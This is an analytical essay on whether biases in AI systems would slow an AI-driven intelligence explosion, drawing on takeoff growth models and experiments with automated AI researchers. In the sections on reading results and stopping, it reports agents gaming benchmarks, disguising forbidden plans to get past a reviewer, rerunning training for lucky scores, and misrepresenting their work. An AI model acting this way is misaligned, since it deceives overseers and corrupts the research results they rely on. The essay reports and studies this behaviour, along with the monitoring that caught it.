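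If judgement in AI research improved during the years the estimates cover, they would put r above its lasting value, because part of the measured progress would be a one-time gain. An estimate based on the early doublings in the second example would be too high for the same reason.

### When bias keeps humans in the loop

Most of these models count researchers without accounting for how good they are. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI does per unit of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

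The estimated return is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion to occur. Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs across 200,000 simulations, and 49 percent of them produced an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli stresses that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

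Bias could reduce either AI's efficiency or its capability in this model. A bias that only makes AI's work worse lowers efficiency, much like a low q, because the model counts doing a task better as efficiency. A bias that makes AI so unreliable at a task that people have to keep doing it limits capability. This can slow research much more, because research needs all its tasks and progress on some cannot fully replace progress on others.

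With Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can substitute for another, the most that unlimited AI labour could achieve is

human research capacity × (share of tasks that only humans can do)^(−2.56).

If people still had to do half the tasks, such as choosing research directions and judging results, even unlimited AI labour could raise total research only about sixfold. If people had to do a tenth of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. A bias confined to a few tasks could therefore slow takeoff more than one that wasted a fifth of the effort on every task, until developers corrected it or worked around it.

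This uneven pattern is quite likely. Models' errors have declined most on problems with checkable answers, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to verify, such as making existing models run faster. They expect it to help less with designing new architectures, where results are harder to verify. AI might then improve quickly at optimising code and mathematics but slowly in other fields.

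### Research judgement in the AI Futures Model

Reasoning quality is more central in the AI Futures Model, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The model includes a variable for research judgement, or "research taste", which is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue and at interpreting the results. After AI has automated coding, computing power for experiments becomes scarce, so the model's fastest takeoffs depend mainly on getting more out of each experiment.

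In the model's median case at the end of 2025, improvements in judgement alone did not produce an explosion. Each doubling of the speed-up from AI took 20 percent longer than the last, but in 38 percent of simulations the doublings got faster. In the group's earlier model, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last. The two models differ mostly because of a new estimate of how quickly AI's research judgement improves.

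The full model also includes growth in computing power. It gave a 26 percent chance that AI would go from fully automating a project's coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 percent chance that it would do so in less than three years. Superintelligence here means an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over a typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. One of the model's developers raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production.

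Starting biases would lower an AGI's initial research judgement in the model. The model assumes that the best human researchers get about 3.7 times as much from an experiment as typical ones, and that this advantage keeps multiplying as judgement improves. If the best researchers are three standard deviations above the average, and removing an AGI's biases were worth one standard deviation, each experiment would become about 1.5 times as valuable. That would speed up progress, but whether the doublings keep getting faster depends on how quickly judgement improves afterwards.

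The developers estimated that rate partly from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various measures. If much of this improvement came from eliminating mistakes, it might not continue once few mistakes are left. The model would then overestimate later growth even if it described early takeoff correctly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that changing one uncertain parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049 (*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, 2026). METR's own model does not separate research judgement from software engineering, so it forecasts when AI will automate research but not the takeoff after that.

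### How long each cycle takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system cannot benefit from a better successor until someone has designed, trained and tested it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and asks how it limits growth, but gives no numerical estimate of r.

Suppose the first doubling of AI's speed takes two years. If each generation then works twice as fast as the last, the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, and any number of doublings would fit into four years. But if no cycle can take less than three months, the first ten doublings take five and a quarter years, and growth after the fourth is only exponential. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to almost nothing.

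*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit when research capacity is plentiful. It adds that rising difficulty can end a period of self-amplification. Improvements that spread between organisations can also sustain acceleration across the field, even if no single organisation could sustain it alone. Correcting a bias would therefore speed up takeoff more if competitors copied the correction.

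Bias may slow takeoff more if AI improves in distinct generations than if it improves continuously. If an overconfident system launches training runs too early and half of them fail and have to be repeated, each successful generation needs an average of two runs in sequence, and takeoff takes twice as long. In the continuous model with λ = 0.5, wasting half the effort lengthened takeoff by only 41 percent, because researchers working in parallel had been duplicating some of each other's work. Runs repeated in sequence have no such duplication to offset the delay.

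Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an unlimited acceleration, because later growth may follow a different pattern. Growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent in successive months would mean AI was improving faster than exponentially, but would not show that it was heading for an explosion with no upper limit.

Takeoff can be dangerously fast even if it never accelerates. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times as fast as it would with humans alone, producing a decade of progress every year. In the illustrative equation, this means a larger k. With β = 0.6, k = 10 and no bias, growth slows throughout, yet software still improves a thousandfold in about a year. A constant bias that wasted half the effort would add only five months, giving people little extra time to correct mistakes.

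### Limits from computing power and experiments

In the software loop, better software is enough to expand research, but in practice AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other preliminary training. If the number of experiments cannot grow, a larger AI workforce may spend much of its time waiting for results.

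Suppose that a fixed supply of experiments, rather than the number of AI researchers, limits research in the first example. The growth rate becomes q^0.5 × A^(−0.4), because better software no longer increases research input. Without bias, a thousandfold improvement then takes 37 years instead of five. Bias that wastes half the experiments raises this to 52 years, a much smaller delay than the shortage of experiments causes.

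Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If a twofold improvement in software lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, the loop is restored and the thousandfold improvement takes five years again. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

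Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a level set by the available training compute. Beyond that level, even brilliant, unbiased researchers would need more chips to raise it further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other resources.

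A shortage of computing power changes which biases matter. A system can try many ideas and use the results to correct its poor judgement if each experiment needs little computing power. But when experiments need a lot, confirmation bias or overconfidence could waste the resource that limits progress, while coding errors would matter less because labour is plentiful.

### Why a delay could make takeoff faster

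Starting biases could also affect when takeoff begins. If poor judgement is the last thing keeping AI below human level, it delays AGI, and companies may keep building data centres in the meantime. AGI would then have much more hardware to run on when it arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in the computing power available for running AI at very roughly 2.5-fold a year, so a two-year delay would mean about six times as much computing power.

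To see the effect, take the first example again and let computing power grow 2.5-fold a year both before and during takeoff, with every extra chip running more AI researchers. These are the times needed for a thousandfold improvement in software:

| | No bias | Half the effort wasted |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives now | 2.6 years | 3.1 years |
| AGI arrives two years later | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |

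In this illustration, the delay affects takeoff speed more than the bias does. A system that arrives two years late and still wastes half its effort completes takeoff faster than an unbiased system would today. If developers reach AGI by correcting the system's judgement, the late takeoff is even faster.

Without bias, a takeoff that starts now would end 2.6 years from now, and the delayed one would end 3.4 years from now. The delay would give people two more years to prepare but 14 months less to react once takeoff begins. Whether this is safer depends on how much they can learn from systems that are not yet AGI.

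The effect also depends on whether companies keep buying chips if AGI is delayed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop, in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. Biases that made AI less useful would reduce that revenue and could slow data centre construction. But investors finance much of the spending based on their expectations, so it might continue for some time even if AI's judgement improved slowly.

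The AI Futures Model, by contrast, tends to produce faster takeoffs when full automation of coding comes early, because some of the conditions that bring that automation forward also speed up later progress. One of its developers doubted this result and suspected that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. A delay caused only by a correctable bias is closer to the developer's case, because correcting the bias would put the accumulated hardware to use all at once. If AGI is late because research is hard, that difficulty would probably slow the takeoff too.

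## Do biases hold back AI systems that do AI research?

In the growth model, bias wasted a share of all research effort. The published estimates do not measure that share, but AI agents now do enough research to show where the waste is likely. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Biases appear to hinder such agents little when a program can score the result, and more when someone has to judge whether an idea is worth trying.

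### An experiment with automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes research projects that AI agents carried out almost from start to finish. In each project, the agents tried to reduce one unwanted tendency, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small open model. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a plan, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and submitted the model to a separate program that scored it on several benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results on a leaderboard.

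For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten tendencies. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

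The comparison favored the agents because they could revise a method after every score, while the researchers couldn't change an idea once they had submitted it. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it included some luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The result is better evidence that making many cheap attempts works than that any one idea was good.

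### Choosing a question

An agent that overrates its favourite idea, or never looks beyond the best-known one, can spend a whole project on the wrong idea. The agents in this experiment stayed close to the dominant approaches in the literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power seeking, 95 percent used a different one. This looks a little like anchoring, though a sensible newcomer would also start with the standard method.

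Bias did not seem to hold the agents back much. Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. When a trial takes half an hour, agents can soon replace a poor starting idea. In two further runs, the agents could use only methods that another model rated as novel. These methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but in a broader audit they did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents had therefore missed at least one better idea in their usual choices.

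Many projects take far longer than half an hour to try, so someone has to judge the idea beforehand. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge ideas for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and it includes only scores that the researchers felt strongly confident about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Another human researcher would agree with them on an estimated 77 percent.

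With so few pairs, 60 percent is hard to tell from guessing. If the pairs were independent, random guessing would score at least that high about one time in 26, and Fable 5 was the best of many models, which makes a lucky score more likely. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite leading on other tests. Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it, so greater general ability had not brought better judgement of these proposals.

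The researchers' own agreement was also low, at only 53 percent before the discussions. *TASTE* measures agreement with the researchers rather than success, since nobody carried out the proposals. If the researchers shared a bias, a model without it would lose marks. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, when the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

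*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness with a different method. It compared more than 90,000 AI proposals in four areas of computer science with what researchers had chosen to work on. The agents were fairly good at finding the general directions but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. In a blind comparison, experts rated the AI proposals closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the agents had probably not found good ideas that people had overlooked.

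Predicting whether a project will work is a form of forecasting, where the evidence is more favourable to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 comparison found that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters at predicting world events. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites work in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. AI may do better at these tasks than on *TASTE* because it can learn from how past forecasts turned out, whereas *TASTE* offers only opinions to learn from.

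### Designing the test

Confirmation bias can do damage at this step, because a researcher who is sure of an idea may design a test that the idea is almost certain to pass. A reviewer can catch this flaw in the plan, but some models are very lenient reviewers. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to separate sound research proposals from unsound ones and compared their answers with expert judgements. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4 percent of the unsound ones.

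With a more aggressive instruction, Llama caught 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4 percent of the sound ones. Suppose it reviews 100 proposals, half of them sound. With the ordinary instruction it approves about 97, of which 51 percent are sound. With the aggressive one it approves about 59, of which 63 percent are sound. The aggressive instruction makes Llama a more useful reviewer, but it still rejects a quarter of the sound proposals and approves about 44 percent of the unsound ones.

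AI also has trouble inventing good tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. But models are improving. METR rated designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

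In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, people had done most of this work. They chose three to five benchmarks for each tendency and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would have an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not score well by improving on only one benchmark. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not work well elsewhere.

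A badly chosen score can mislead even a diligent agent. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, and reports that the agents often misunderstood a task's purpose when they were given a score as a proxy for it.

### Running it

Biases probably matter least when an agent is carrying out a well-defined task, because the code either works or fails. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, measures the length of the tasks models can complete by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, public models could complete tasks of about an hour with a 50% success rate. By November 2026, they could do so for tasks of up to 27 hours. This task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched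 or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The trend in task length is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the task lengths by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 27 hours into 62 or 12.

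In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR also tested how much newer AI helps people with a well-defined task. It randomly assigned people to work with Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The script's speed can be measured directly, which leaves little room for wishful thinking about whether it has improved.

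AI agents can still fail at tasks that are easy to check. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed about 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models. Programs can test much of this code, so the agents probably failed mainly because the work was hard, not because of a bias.

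### Reading the result

A researcher who wants an idea to work can easily mistake luck for success. Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods, and chance moves each score by about three points (one standard deviation). The best score will be about eight points too high on average. An overconfident researcher would report those eight points as an improvement, while an unbiased one would expect the method to score lower next time.

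Chen, Wen and Kirchner used several safeguards that work whether or not the agent is biased. They tested the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, where a lucky score was unlikely to repeat. In all ten projects, the top method still beat the untrained model. Each agent also had to describe its method before training, and the system locked the description before any result came in, so the agent could not change its reasons to fit the score. Another model compared the description with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way.

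These precautions were necessary. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that AI systems still sometimes cheat and misrepresent their work. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the experiment's 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) as cheating. Some agents had copied a benchmark's format into their training data, and some had disguised a forbidden plan so the reviewer would accept it. None of these attempts reached the top three on the leaderboard. At Arcadia Impact, agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly, and it was hard to predict when they would.

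An AI agent may report false results because it honestly overrates its work or because it is concealing a shortcut. Independent tests can expose both problems, but better calibration would reduce only the first, because cheating is not itself a cognitive bias.

Human readers are a less dependable safeguard. Each run at Arcadia Impact produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of technical jargon, and the people who read them often formed wrong impressions. The reviewers for *IdeaTaste* found AI proposals strongest in presentation, which could make the problem worse because a clear report is easier to believe.

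### Deciding when to stop

A research agent can waste effort by sticking with a failing method too long, or report noise as a finding by stopping after a lucky result. Most of the models in Xiao and Yu's search experiment were less likely to change course after a series of failures, which suggests that research agents might persist with bad methods. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents dropped their first type of training once another scored higher, both on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and on concealing uncertainty. The leaderboard may have helped by repeatedly showing them that something else worked better.

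Agents sometimes kept trying until they got a lucky score. In 26 of the 39 flagged cases, an agent trained and scored the same model again. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If chance varies the scores with a standard deviation of three points, the best of ten identical runs will be nearly five points too high on average. One such rerun reached the top three, though its method was already effective.

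People had also fixed the final stopping point in advance, at 48 hours or when the scores stopped rising. This works for a project with a score and a small budget. An agent deciding whether to abandon a year-long programme would need to judge what it might still find by continuing, and the experiment provides little evidence about how well it would do that.

### Letting a checker decide

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far a good checker can replace unbiased judgement. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, so a computer could check every step, as with the Navier–Stokes proof. The check did not depend on how confident Alpöge and Claude were.

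In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Nobody could have read it that quickly. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed a later, 76,000-line version. With any proof of this kind, people still have to check that the final statement means what mathematicians mean by it and that the proof does not rely on an extra assumption. That takes judgement, but they have far less text to read.

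Alpöge and Claude could not use Lean to decide which approach to try, so an overconfident choice might have wasted weeks of their work. Biases can therefore slow research even when a computer checks the results, but they cannot leave a false step in the finished proof.

### How much of AI research can a program check?

Programs can measure many results in AI research, though never with the certainty of a proof checked in Lean. They can measure how fast code runs, how well a model predicts text and how many test questions it answers correctly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* predicts that AI research will be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, partly because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Agents can make a change, see whether it helps and try again, while a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow.

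Progress has been fastest where checking is easy. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a recent acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Optimizing a score can damage abilities that the score does not measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check used only a few hundred test questions, so it could not reliably detect a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points. In all ten projects, the winning method passed this check but lowered the model's score for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. An unbiased agent could have made the same mistake, because the score did not include the information it needed.

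Results from small experiments may also not hold for the largest models, and a company that wants to test an idea in a full training run may have to wait three months or more. In one encouraging case, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to reduce all ten unwanted tendencies at once. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's score in a safety audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic had fully trained and released. However, another AI ran the audit, and Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not new training methods.

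Safety is the hardest part of AI research to check, because it depends on how a future system will behave. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe without intending to deceive them. An overall safety assessment combines many findings, and research agents that share training data are likely to share errors. Suppose a company relies on 20 findings, each with a 5 percent chance of being wrong. All 20 will almost never be wrong together if the errors are independent, but if they all depend on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, the whole assessment fails one time in 20.

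Biases could therefore slow safety research more than research that makes AI more capable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner raise the related concern that some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. During a fast takeoff, capabilities could improve through thousands of quick trials while safety research was delayed by its need for slower evidence and better judgement.

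### Would weak judgement slow the feedback loop?

Both sides have good arguments, and which is stronger depends mainly on how long a trial takes. Suppose one research idea in ten works, and the *TASTE* scores measured how often a judge picks a working idea over one that fails. A model would then be right 60 percent of the time and a researcher 77 percent. Suppose each compares a set of ideas in pairs, keeps the winners until one is left, and tests that idea. The table shows how long each would take on average to find an idea that works, running one trial at a time.

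| | Model (60%) | Researcher (77%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed, choosing from two ideas each time | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Trials needed, choosing from eight ideas each time | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Time with half-hour trials, choosing from eight | 3.1 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Time with three-month trials, choosing from eight | 18 months | 10 months |

When choosing between two ideas, the model gets about four-fifths as many successes as the researcher from the same number of trials, which would make takeoff 12 percent longer in the growth equation with λ = 0.5. When choosing among eight, it gets only about half as many, which would make takeoff nearly 40 percent longer. Good judgement matters more when there are many ideas for each trial, which is likely if AI labour becomes plentiful while computing power stays scarce.

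But if a trial takes half an hour, there is little reason to choose among the eight ideas. An agent could test all of them in four hours, or in half an hour with eight chips. If each trial takes three months on one cluster, testing all eight would take two years. Weak judgement would therefore hardly matter for research that depends on small experiments, but it could be a serious handicap for research that needs large ones.

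The pace of AI research so far gives some support to the view that weak judgement matters little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research there. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

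Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. The doubling rules out the most pessimistic views about how much computing power limits research, since extra labour evidently sped research up, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

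The doubling is weak evidence about AI's own judgement, because people still supplied much of the judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A laboratory could double its pace in this way even if its agents were poor judges, but each further increase would leave people with more results to assess in the same number of hours.

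Real work also exposes weaknesses that benchmarks miss. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside companies, and found that estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees. Neither study isolates the effect of bias, since unclear instructions and missing background knowledge could also explain these results.

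Developers may be able to use experiment results to improve an AI system's judgement. An agent that runs thousands of small experiments produces a record of which ideas worked, and a developer could train the next model to predict those outcomes. That would reduce overconfidence about small experiments first, though the improvement might not carry over to large projects.
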